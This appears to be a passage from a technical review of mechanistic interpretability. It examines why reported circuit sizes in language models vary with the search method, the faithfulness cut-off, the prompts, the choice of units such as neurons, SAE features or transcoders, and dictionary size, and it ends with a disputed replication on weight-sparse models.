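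The table shows their results for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Accuracy is the share of sentences on which the circuit gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. The full model scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%.

| Search | Cut edges carry | Edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Values from a corrupted sentence | 353 | 90.8% |
| ACDC | Zero | 2,195 | 87.5% |
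| Edge Pruning, all next tokens | Values from a corrupted sentence | 499 | 97.0% |
| Edge Pruning, right answer only | Values from a corrupted sentence | 320 | 98.7% |
| DiscoGP | Zero | 987 | 99.95% |
| Exhaustive search within 11 edges | Zero | 3 | 86.7% |

Every row except the last gives averages over several runs. For the last row, Chen and colleagues started with the 11 edges shared by a set of separately found circuits and tested their subsets. The 11 edges alone exceeded 90% accuracy, and three of them were enough for 86.7%. Those three lead from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Accuracy is a lenient standard, since a circuit only has to rank the right name first, even by a tiny margin. But the three-edge circuit is about as accurate as ACDC's 2,195-edge circuit with the same treatment of cut edges, so ACDC's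 edge count is very weak evidence of how many edges the task needs.

### Faithfulness as a function of size

Lowering the required accuracy from nearly 100% to 87% shrank the smallest known circuit from hundreds of edges to three. Each search therefore gives a curve, in which faithfulness generally rises with the number of edges, and a reported size is one point on it. Researchers usually pick the point by fixing either the size or the faithfulness and reporting the other.

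For ten language and arithmetic tasks in five models, Kisako and colleagues tested circuits at two fixed sizes, the top 2.5% and top 5% of edges, and also found the smallest circuit with faithfulness above 0.85. With 2.5% of the edges in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, faithfulness was 1.13 for subject-verb agreement, 0.98 for spelling out a sum in words, and only 0.60 for working out the sum. These three circuits are the same size by construction, but to reach the 0.85 target, the agreement circuit needs at most 2.5% of the edges, while the arithmetic circuit almost certainly needs more.

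Fixing a circuit's size can also add edges that its task doesn't need. In Qwen3-8B, the 2.5% circuit for spelling out sums could also do some of the arithmetic, with a faithfulness of 0.48 compared with 0.60 for the arithmetic task's own circuit. Under the 0.85 target, the spelling circuit was less able to do arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues think this is because the target removed extra edges that the fixed-size circuit had picked up. Their main finding, that arithmetic and language tasks use largely separate circuits, held under all three rules. The cut-off seems to affect which circuits resemble each other less than it affects their size.

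The area under the curve, or between it and a faithfulness of 1, summarises the whole curve in a single number. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) uses this approach to compare search methods. It works for ranking searches on the same task, because a better search reaches high faithfulness with fewer edges, but it's less useful for comparing the complexity of tasks. Suppose one behaviour needs 1% of a model's edges and another needs 4%. If we weight all sizes equally, the two areas differ by at most about 0.04, because both circuits are faithful at almost every size. Comparing the curves at small sizes is more informative. The conclusion that one behaviour needs fewer edges is safest when its curve is higher throughout that range and under more than one search method.

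### Different prompts, different circuits

A circuit's size also depends on how the prompt presents the task. Bhaskar and colleagues had CodeLlama-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, evaluate logical expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". One version of the prompt gave instructions, and the other gave three worked examples. Using Edge Pruning, they found a circuit of 1,041 edges for the instructions and one of 1,464 for the examples, out of 3.9 million. Each circuit's accuracy was within three percentage points of the full model's. The second circuit was 41% larger, although the expressions and answers were of the same kind. The 653 edges that the circuits shared still got 72.5% of the instruction prompts right on their own, compared with 82% for the full model. Much of the difference in size may therefore come from reading the prompt rather than from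 evaluating the expressions.

Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit search would reveal that its prompts call on two different mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of the boxes. In Llama-3.1-8B, circuits found for one task failed on the other, with faithfulness of −0.17 and 0.12. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the circuits found on each task alone. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. In the mixed circuit, 28% of the edges belonged to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the entity-binding circuit. The mixed circuit's size and faithfulness did not reveal that it contained two mechanisms.

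They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of items involved, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants:

- In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant.
- In 86, only one of the two circuits did.
- In 7, neither did.

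The cases where a circuit transfers in only one direction are the most relevant to size. For addition in Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found mostly on sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, but the circuit for two numbers failed on three. In entity binding, a circuit found on questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Two researchers studying entity binding in the same model with the same method could find circuits that share less than half their edges if they chose different positions in the list.

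To address this, Rai and colleagues group the prompts by their edge scores and search for a circuit in each group. On GPT-2 small, this cleanly separated indirect-object prompts from a sequence-completion task. It also separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, and in four of those pairs each group's circuit then clearly covered a different variant. For the other pairs, the results were not consistently better than with random groups. In these within-task tests they also had to set the number of groups by hand, because the automatic rule split the prompts too finely. So we cannot yet tell from the data how many mechanisms a behaviour has, and any total count depends on that number.

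Sun found a similar problem with addition in Gemma-2-2B, a smaller open model. He divided the problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight. To avoid choosing a cut-off for the circuit, he scored every edge by the effect of ablating it, then compared the subtasks' rankings of the edges using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. If a correlation of 0.6 counts as the same circuit, the 64 subtasks fall into about five families. A threshold of 0.4 gives one family, and as the threshold approaches 1, the number of families rises to 64.

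The families seem to reflect real differences in how the model adds. Problems where the first number is longer form a different family from problems where the second is longer, and in some cases the model's accuracy on a subtask changes by more than 20 percentage points when the lengths are swapped. The rule for addition is short and does not depend on the order of the numbers. A model that handles the two orders with partly separate mechanisms can need a larger circuit for "addition" than the rule requires, and a researcher who tests only one family will get a smaller count.

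### How much do prompts share?

One can also find a circuit for each prompt and keep the parts that recur, instead of combining the scores first. Li and Subramani did this in five models, with 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks, ranging from addition to school science questions. For each prompt, they kept the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. A task's circuit was made up of the nodes kept for at least half of its prompts. They checked whether each circuit was consistent, meaning that it contains most of each prompt's nodes, and specific, meaning that ablating it hurts its own task more than other tasks.

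With whole attention heads and MLPs as nodes, the circuits were consistent across prompts but not specific to their task. Under EAP-IG, a median of 89% of each prompt's nodes belonged to the task's circuit, but ablating that circuit reduced accuracy on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With individual neurons as nodes, this difference was 29 points, but only about 4% of each prompt's neurons belonged to the task's circuit. At that rate, in the model with the fewest neurons (229,376), only about 900 of the roughly 22,900 neurons in each prompt's circuit would belong to the task's circuit.

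Researchers also choose the threshold for how often a node must recur, here half the prompts. When the threshold is raised to 85% of prompts, the average share of heads and MLPs that recur falls to 61%, and at 100% it falls to 39%. For neurons, the share is already close to zero at 85%, so a strict enough threshold leaves the neuron circuit for nearly any task almost empty.

Circuits also include components that are not specific to their task, which makes circuit size harder to interpret as a measure of complexity. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. A node count for any of these tasks therefore includes components that the model appears to need regardless of the task. Subtracting the shared components may not fix this, because Li and Subramani found that the remaining ones are usually not specific to the task either. Addition was the exception.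 Ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

### Does a behaviour have only one circuit?

A measured circuit size may describe only one of several different circuits for the same behaviour. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) called this possibility perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery, and Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for it. Using the penalty on reused edges, they found two indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both get every sentence right with all other edges set to zero. The two circuits share 96 edges, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, 20 runs from different random starts had only 20 edges in common.

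Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If each edge adds a roughly independent amount to the final logit gap, the answer depends only on the total, and many different sets of edges have nearly the same total. Suppose 40 edges each add 0.1 to the gap, and a gap of 2.0 is enough. Any 20 of them are then enough, which gives about 138 billion equally good circuits, all with 20 edges, and some pairs of these circuits share no edges. In an idealised case like this, the size is well defined even though the circuit is not unique. Their two circuits were also similar in size, although the search's penalty on the number of edges partly determines the size.

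They also argue that such alternatives are all active when the model runs normally, but their own measurements leave room for doubt. When they removed the first circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though the rest of the model still contained more than 90% of the second circuit's edges. Either the second circuit cannot work without the 96 shared edges, or the thousands of other edges interfere with it. In both cases, the second circuit does not take over when the first is removed. It may give the right answers only when the search has turned off everything else, a possibility that a later section discusses.

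The choice of prompts also affects which edges a circuit appears to need. When Chen and colleagues removed the three edges of their smallest circuit from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52%. When they barred the search from using those edges, it found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. But the indirect-object sentences come in two forms, depending on which name appears first, and when the team searched separately for each form, it found accurate circuits that used none of the three edges.

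Networks can also have backup parts that compensate when another part is ablated. Chen and colleagues describe two examples. Wang and colleagues (2022) found attention heads in GPT-2 small that do little in normal use but supply the right name once the heads that usually do so are ablated. McGrath and colleagues (2023) saw other components make up for an ablated attention layer, and called this the hydra effect. Backups make circuit size ambiguous, because a circuit must include them to score well on completeness but not on faithfulness.

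Redundant edges can also mislead a search that tests one edge at a time. With the rest of the model intact, removing any one of Chen and colleagues' three edges leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two drops it to about 31%. A greedy search that reached these edges early would delete whichever it tested first and then have to keep the other two. Testing order does affect the result in practice. When the team changed only the order in which ACDC visited the attention heads within each layer, its circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

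## How much does the count change with the unit chosen?

The indirect-object circuits of 3 to 2,195 edges came from different searches, but they all used attention heads and whole MLPs as units. The count can also change when the task and model stay fixed and only the units differ. On subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues made circuits about 100 times smaller by counting a different set of numbers inside the same MLPs.

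### Two ways to list an MLP's parts

Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers, using four sets of sentences. The simplest set has openings like "The parents", which should be followed by "are". Another has the structure of "The keys on the cabinet", and two contain a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". For each set, they scored every unit on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether one noun is singular or plural. They then built circuits from the highest-scoring units and tested them on 40 new pairs. They repeated this for each kind of unit and plotted faithfulness and circuit completeness against the number of nodes, averaged over the four sets.

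Each MLP in this model has 14,336 neurons and mixes their activations into the 4,096 outputs that it adds to the residual stream. A circuit's nodes can be either the activations or the outputs. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features had used the outputs. When the team used the activations instead, circuits needed about 100 times fewer nodes, even though each MLP has 3.5 times as many activations as outputs.

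Circuits of activations are probably smaller than circuits of outputs because each neuron spreads its activation over all 4,096 outputs. If one neuron detects a plural subject, a circuit of activations can capture that signal with a single node. A circuit of outputs needs a large share of the 4,096 entries, because each carries only a little of the signal. Researchers call the activations a privileged basis because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, which makes training more likely to align meaningful signals with single neurons. The network does nothing comparable to individual outputs. Arora and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and the importance scores fit it. The scores for activations were more extreme, so a few top-ranked nodes had a large combined effect. The important activations were spread over the model's depth, while the important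 outputs were nearly all in the last two layers.

Even with activations as the nodes, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by changing the attribution method. They had started with a variant of the gradient averaging in EAP-IG, with ten steps. RelP needs only one gradient, taken in a copy of the model where attention patterns and scaling factors stay frozen, as in an attribution graph, along with part of each neuron's nonlinear function. A unit's score is then

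$$\text{score}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial\, m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference in the unit's activation between the two sentences and $m_{\text{frozen}}$ is the logit gap in the frozen copy.

A neuron in Llama multiplies two numbers that it computes from its input. Scoring each number by multiplying it by its gradient counts the product twice. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but each number gets a score of 6, for a total of 12. RelP therefore halves the gradient wherever it passes through such a product.

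With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness, roughly matching SAE features. The model has about 459,000 neurons at each token position. RelP only slightly improved the circuits of SAE features from dictionaries trained on MLP outputs, and did not improve those from dictionaries trained on the residual stream. Part of the apparent advantage of features over neurons therefore came from a weakness in how researchers ranked the neurons. The team ran all the tests on the original model, so the frozen copy affected only the ranking.

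The result also holds when the search has no twin sentences to compare with, and in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. But the evidence comes from one family of simple, templated tasks. Arora and colleagues also traced neurons for state capitals, addition and antonyms, but did not compare those counts with SAE feature counts. Their circuit for one question about a state capital had 257 neurons, after they removed 12 that appeared in every dataset they traced.

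The figure of 200 also counts only MLP neurons, so it excludes the attention heads that move "plural" from the subject to the verb, even though they keep running. The circuit is also hardly small when measured in edges. When the team pruned the edges among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

### Feature dictionaries have no natural size

A model's architecture fixes how many neurons it has, but the person training a dictionary chooses how many features it has. A larger dictionary does not simply add new features to the old ones.

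Researchers noticed early that features split as dictionaries grow. For example, a feature for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) became three features in a larger dictionary: one for the letters, one for the digits and one for encoded text. A task circuit that contains the original feature may need three nodes in its place when rebuilt with the larger dictionary, although the model has not changed.

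*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a different effect, in which features merge. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The penalty on active features favours the larger dictionary. For a task that covers all nine combinations, switching to the larger dictionary increases the circuit from six features to nine but reduces L0 from two to one, even though the network's computation is the same.

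Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 small and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and adding them improved the reconstruction and raised L0. Others overlapped with existing features, so the team swapped them in for the ones they resembled. These swaps also improved the reconstruction on average, but lowered L0. The L0 of a larger dictionary is therefore the net result of two opposite changes, and we can't work out the size of either from the total alone.

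Leask and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the feature directions of other SAEs. A feature for Einstein broke down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Counting "Einstein" as one unit hides these parts, but the parts come from another dictionary whose size someone also had to choose. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, and suggest trying several sizes and picking the one that suits the task.

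Feature absorption, which occurs when one feature implies another, can also distort the count. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for plural nouns and a feature for the word "keys". Both features would normally be active on "keys". If the "keys" feature also includes the plural direction, the plural feature can stay off on that word, which leaves one active feature instead of two. The plural feature then seems to detect plural nouns in general but misses "keys". An agreement circuit that contains only the plural feature would fail on "The keys on the cabinet", and a circuit that covers the exceptions needs an extra node for each absorbed word.

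### A second training run finds different features

Even with the size fixed, training an SAE twice gives two different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. TopK autoencoders, described below, varied more between runs than an older type did at the same sparsity.

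In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) repeated the test for transcoders at several dictionary sizes. They trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, each with exactly 64 active features per token. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder in the pair had a feature with closely matching encoder and decoder vectors.

| Features in the dictionary | Recurring features | Share of the dictionary | Share of all activations |
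|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% |

A dictionary about 30 times larger had only about twice as many recurring features. The active count is 64 in every row, but in the smallest dictionary an average of about 19 of those features would recur in a second run, compared with only about 9 in the largest.

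The counts may still be useful when features vary between runs, because the features that recur may matter most. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each SAE feature is to have a similar one in another run. Stable features contributed most to reconstructing the activations and to the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. A circuit that keeps only high-scoring features should therefore contain a larger share of stable features than the set counted by L0, which gives every active feature the same weight.

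Gerasimov and colleagues also found that groups of unstable features cover the same few dimensions in every run, so these features are not just noise. Each run divides those dimensions up differently. For example, two runs might describe the same plane with different pairs of directions. Since the dimensions recur, one could count them instead of the features.

### Researchers set L0 themselves

In a TopK autoencoder, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets all others to zero, so the active feature count (L0) equals $k$ by design, whether the token is easy or hard. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, who introduced this design for language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), considered this a limitation and would have preferred to fix only the average count.

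They also measured how the reconstruction error depends on the number of features in the dictionary, $n$, and the number active, $k$. For GPT-4's activations they fitted

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50\,+\,0.26\ln k\,-\,0.017\ln n\,-\,0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32\,-\,0.085\ln k}$$

where an error of 1 is what one gets by always predicting the average activation. The last term stands for error that remains however large the dictionary gets. The formula lets us trade one number for the other. With about a million features and 32 active, the error is 0.36. A dictionary of 32,768 features needs about 260 active to do equally well. Two teams could study the same model, insist on the same reconstruction quality, and report active counts that differ by a factor of eight.

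At the extreme of this trade-off, L0 becomes meaningless. Gao and colleagues point out in the same paper that an infinitely wide dictionary could have one feature for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single active feature, but reveal no structure.

Larger dictionaries generally did better by other standards as well, for example at having a feature that picks out a known property such as sentiment. Raising $k$, the number of active features, had mixed effects. The dictionaries became better at picking out known properties, and removing one feature disturbed fewer of the next-token scores, but simple patterns of tokens explained the features less well. In GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, the gains reversed at 512 active features. None of these standards gives a single best L0.

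### Is there a correct L0?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0, the average number of features an SAE activates per input, has a correct value and that most SAEs fall below it. They built artificial data from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at once. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly, while one trained with an L0 of 5 learned only mixtures of them.

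The SAE mixes features because this lowers the reconstruction error. If eleven features are present and the SAE can use only five, it reduces the error by adding to each feature a little of the features that tend to occur with it and subtracting a little of those that tend not to. With an L0 of 5, an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88, while the trained SAE reached 2.73, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct one. An L0 of 18, which was too high, also produced mixtures, but the SAE still learned many features correctly.

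The true features of a real model are unknown, so the team looked for mixing by measuring the average similarity between feature directions, which is higher when mixed features share components. They trained SAEs with a range of L0 values on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near that value also did best across a set of over 100 tests of how well a few features can identify a property of a text. In a quick search of publicly available SAEs, the team found that L0 values below 100 were very common.

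If about 200 is right for these models, L0 would partly measure something about the model, and many published counts would be too low. But the method is better at ruling out low values than at finding the right one. In one Gemma layer, similarity was almost flat over a wide range above 200. In another, at an L0 of 750, some features appeared to be active too often and others too rarely, so a single setting may not suit all features. The method also needs support from labelled tests, because similarity matched their results imperfectly at high L0. A rule based on description length, covered in a later section, can only compare dictionaries that reconstruct about equally well.

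Even a correct L0 would be an average over a large sample of text. Comparing tokens or behaviours requires a dictionary in which the number of active features can vary from token to token. SAEs that apply a fixed threshold to each feature allow this, as does BatchTopK, which fixes the total number of active features for a batch but lets individual tokens have more or fewer.

### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

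The transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues each imitate one MLP, while a feature in Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoders can help reconstruct the outputs of many. If several layers in a row strengthen the same signal, per-layer transcoders will tend to have a feature for it in each layer, but a single cross-layer feature can represent it across all of them. The cross-layer graph then has fewer nodes, which seems right if we want to count each signal once.

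Because a cross-layer feature can write to the outputs of several layers, a graph built from such features can also leave out steps that the model takes. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model might work out "Texas" in one layer and use it to get "Austin" in a later one. A cross-layer feature that responds to "Dallas" and "capital" together could write "Texas" to the earlier layer's output and "Austin" to the later one's. Both outputs would be correct, but the graph would go straight from the question to the answer, with one active feature instead of two.

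*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows a transcoder replacing a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps in a small logical network whose true circuit is known. Common sparsity penalties encouraged the replacement. The paper also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related warning sign in two open cross-layer transcoders, where the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the model.

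Cross-layer transcoders don't always collapse the intermediate steps. Anthropic researchers used one on the Dallas question in a different model and found a separate group of features for Texas. Arora and colleagues found a similar group of neurons in Llama. When they suppressed it, the model still named a state capital, but not the Texan one, which is good evidence for an intermediate step. A cross-layer graph can preserve the steps, but a short path in the graph is weak evidence that the model takes few steps.

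### Many transcoder features are neurons in disguise

Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons and learned features gave similar counts is less surprising if many of the features match single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the neurons of the MLPs they imitate. They called a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely matched those of the same neuron. Neuron features were a minority of each transcoder's features, but they were active more than ten times as often as the others and made up over half of all feature activations in late layers. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one transcoder, and about 38% for that one.

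Neuron features are also the part of the dictionary that best matches what the MLP does. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder in one layer of Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3, as did the neuron features alone. The remaining features scored about 0.05. At most of the dictionary sizes in the table above, neuron features made up more than half of the recurring features.

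The counts in the two kinds of unit still differ. A neuron feature typically fires about a third as often as its neuron. Neurons also have no L0 of their own, because in these models their activations are almost never exactly zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore counted neurons as "on" only if their activations were among the strongest, about 50 per layer on each token. They also counted each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations, because the two signs respond to different inputs. A researcher who switches from features to neurons to avoid choosing L0 therefore still has to choose a cut-off.

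Transcoders capture some things that neurons do not. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for a unit that fires on each. The best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in close to none. In another example, the model's representation of "red" involved three neurons that each responded to several unrelated things, and the transcoder combined a few neurons into a feature for red alone. The overlap between transcoder features and neurons was also much smaller in early layers. The study covered only base models and mostly English text, and its cross-layer results were preliminary.

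### Can we rely on units that the architecture picks out?

Some units are arguably better to count than others. Neurons exist in the model before anyone studies it, and unlike learned features, they do not depend on the training seed or size of a dictionary. Each neuron also has its own nonlinear function, which the entries of the MLP's output do not. For counting parts of an MLP, the results above very strongly favour neurons over MLP outputs and give a reasonable case for preferring them to learned features.

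Meaningful units are likely to lie along a privileged basis, but that does not guarantee one concept per neuron, as the neurons for "red" show. For a behaviour that depends on a particular phrase, the neuron count may be high because the model spreads a single concept over many neurons. The argument also does not extend to the residual stream, which applies no separate nonlinear function to its entries, so nothing in the architecture singles them out. For a behaviour that depends mainly on moving information between tokens, counting neurons would miss most of the mechanism. A neuron count is best read as the number of MLP parts a network uses, which may be larger or smaller than the number of concepts.

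### Are ratios safer than totals?

The other way to handle this is to compare two behaviours within one decomposition instead of relying on absolute numbers. If a larger dictionary splits every feature into three, both circuits triple in size and their ratio stays the same. Some evidence suggests the problem may be milder than the colour-and-shape example implies. Arora and colleagues found that agreement circuits in Gemma-2-2B were about the same size with a dictionary of 16,000 features as with one of 65,000.

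The ratio between two behaviours' counts stays the same only if a change of units changes both counts by the same factor, and the mechanisms described above affect behaviours unevenly. In the example with colours and shapes, a task that covers all nine combinations needs six features in the small dictionary and nine in the large one. A task that involves only the three colours as plain words might need three features in both, so the ratio between the tasks would rise from 2 to 3 in the same model. Ratios could also change considerably with real dictionaries, because a phrase may have its own transcoder feature but no neuron, while agreement needs about as many units in either basis. Behaviours that rely on early layers, where transcoder features and neurons overlap least, are probably affected most.

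Arora and colleagues' plots average over their four sets of sentences, so they do not show whether the sets keep the same order when the units change. A simple test of any claim that one behaviour is more complex than another is to measure both in neurons and in dictionaries of two or three sizes, at the same faithfulness and with the same attribution method. If the order holds throughout, the claim depends much less on the choice of unit. This test does not work for active feature counts in a TopK dictionary, because every token has the same count.

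## Can a small circuit be one the model does not use?

Chen and colleagues' second indirect-object circuit may give the right answers only when everything else in the model is switched off. If a search finds such a circuit while the full model does the task some other way, we learn little about the model from the circuit's size. This possibility is central to a dispute about weight-sparse models, which OpenAI researchers train with almost all weights fixed at zero.

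### The original claim

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that weight-sparse models have much smaller circuits than dense models do. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They began with dense matrices and kept fewer entries as training went on, until halfway through, when about one weight in a thousand was non-zero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream. That discourages the model from spreading one concept over many units, so each behaviour should need fewer parts.

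"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" compares circuit sizes in a sparse model and a dense model that predict Python equally well. It uses 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as whether ".add" or "+=" should follow a variable that holds a set or a string. For each task, it searches both models for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right token, so 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 0.86. The search learns an on/off mask for every node and fixes each switched-off node at its mean activation over general training text. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges, and the ratio was similar at every loss tested.

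The circuit for closing a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes. One neuron in the first MLP responds to either kind of opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to attend to the opening quote, then copies the second neuron's signal, whose sign determines which closing quote gets the higher logit. The remaining nodes are reads from and writes to the residual stream. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's channels to the rest of the model.

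Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test. They ablated only the circuit's nodes, and performance on the tasks collapsed. They still describe circuit size as "only a proxy for interpretability", and spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits working out by hand what the nodes do.

Of the three tasks, the one that gives the best evidence that a full model uses the mechanism found in its circuit is closing a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. In the circuit, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, and a later head turns the average into a yes or no. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so if the model uses this mechanism, it should close a long nested list with only one bracket. The full, unpruned model did make that error, and so did dense models of similar ability. The sparse model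 also closed a flat list with two brackets when a code comment before the list contained unmatched opening brackets.

The size of this circuit is less certain than its mechanism. Gao and colleagues draw it with 7 nodes and 4 edges, but they leave out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that the search had kept. One of the omitted layers mostly amplifies the bracket signal from the layer before, so they deleted it and scaled up the earlier signal to compensate. To test this, they replaced the omitted layer's contribution with a fixed linear function of the earlier signal. The loss on general text rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. This is good evidence that the layer is redundant, but the count describes a simplified version of the model. They warn that this kind of rescaling can hide superposition if used freely.

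### A replication with doubts

A researcher in Anthropic's fellows programme, who posts on LessWrong as jacob_drori, repeated the work in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. "Unfaithful" here means that a circuit does not reflect how the model computes its answer. Such a circuit can still have a faithfulness score close to 1, because the score only measures how well the circuit performs.

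The models were smaller, with two layers, and learned from simple English stories. The circuit sizes are in nodes. There were three tasks:

- Pronoun matching, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he".
- A simplified indirect-object task, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him".
- Choosing between a question mark and a full stop at the end of a sentence.

On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

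Gao and colleagues set ablated nodes to their means. jacob_drori found that setting them to zero usually gave much smaller circuits, and used zeros from then on. For pronoun matching, this reduced the circuit from roughly 100 nodes to roughly 10. The effect may depend on the models, since a commenter on the post wrote that they had generally found the opposite in their experiments.

The next test used an arbitrary task that a language model would not be expected to learn. After a sentence like "when rita went to the woods," the target was now "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the right token a probability above 0.95. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is mildly reassuring, but with about 20 more the search could produce a behaviour that the model does not have. A 30-node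 circuit for a task of this kind is therefore weak evidence of anything in the model.

Some nodes also played different roles in the circuit and in the full model. In one circuit for the question-mark task, a node distinguished questions from statements and lowered the question mark's logit accordingly. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence did not depend on whether the sentence was a question. In a pronoun circuit, the only attention head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens, whereas in the full model it attended strongly to the name. The circuit did not need that pattern because it kept only channels that are active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere, so an even average still carried the name's gender. Counting this circuit's nodes therefore leaves out the ones that direct the head's attention in the full model.

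Ablating only the circuit's nodes, as Gao and colleagues did, might not reveal that the model does not use the circuit. The ablation shows that the full model needs those nodes, but they can play a different role there than they do in the circuit.

The most direct evidence that it can comes from the indirect-object task. The search used only sentences in which the two people have opposite genders, where two rules give the same answers. The first rule, which is correct, picks the pronoun that matches the first name, and the second picks the pronoun that does not match the second name. The rules disagree on same-gender sentences such as "when rita was at the house, mia hugged", where the first gives "her" and the second "him". The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender sentences, so it could not have relied on the second rule. jacob_drori ran the search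 100 times with different random starts and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences.

Circuits from different runs can differ in structure and still compute the same function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares 75 circuits for copying a sequence, found in five models on words of different frequency. The circuits differed in structure but worked on one another's words, and for all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave the same pattern. In the indirect-object case, however, the circuits computed different functions, and many did not describe the model correctly.

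The full model may still contain both rules. It did slightly better on opposite-gender sentences (0.89), which is consistent with a weak version of the second rule helping there. In that case, the search would have isolated a real but minor part of the mechanism. Either way, the node count would be misleading, because it would describe a rule that does not explain the model's answers.

### How a circuit succeeds by accident

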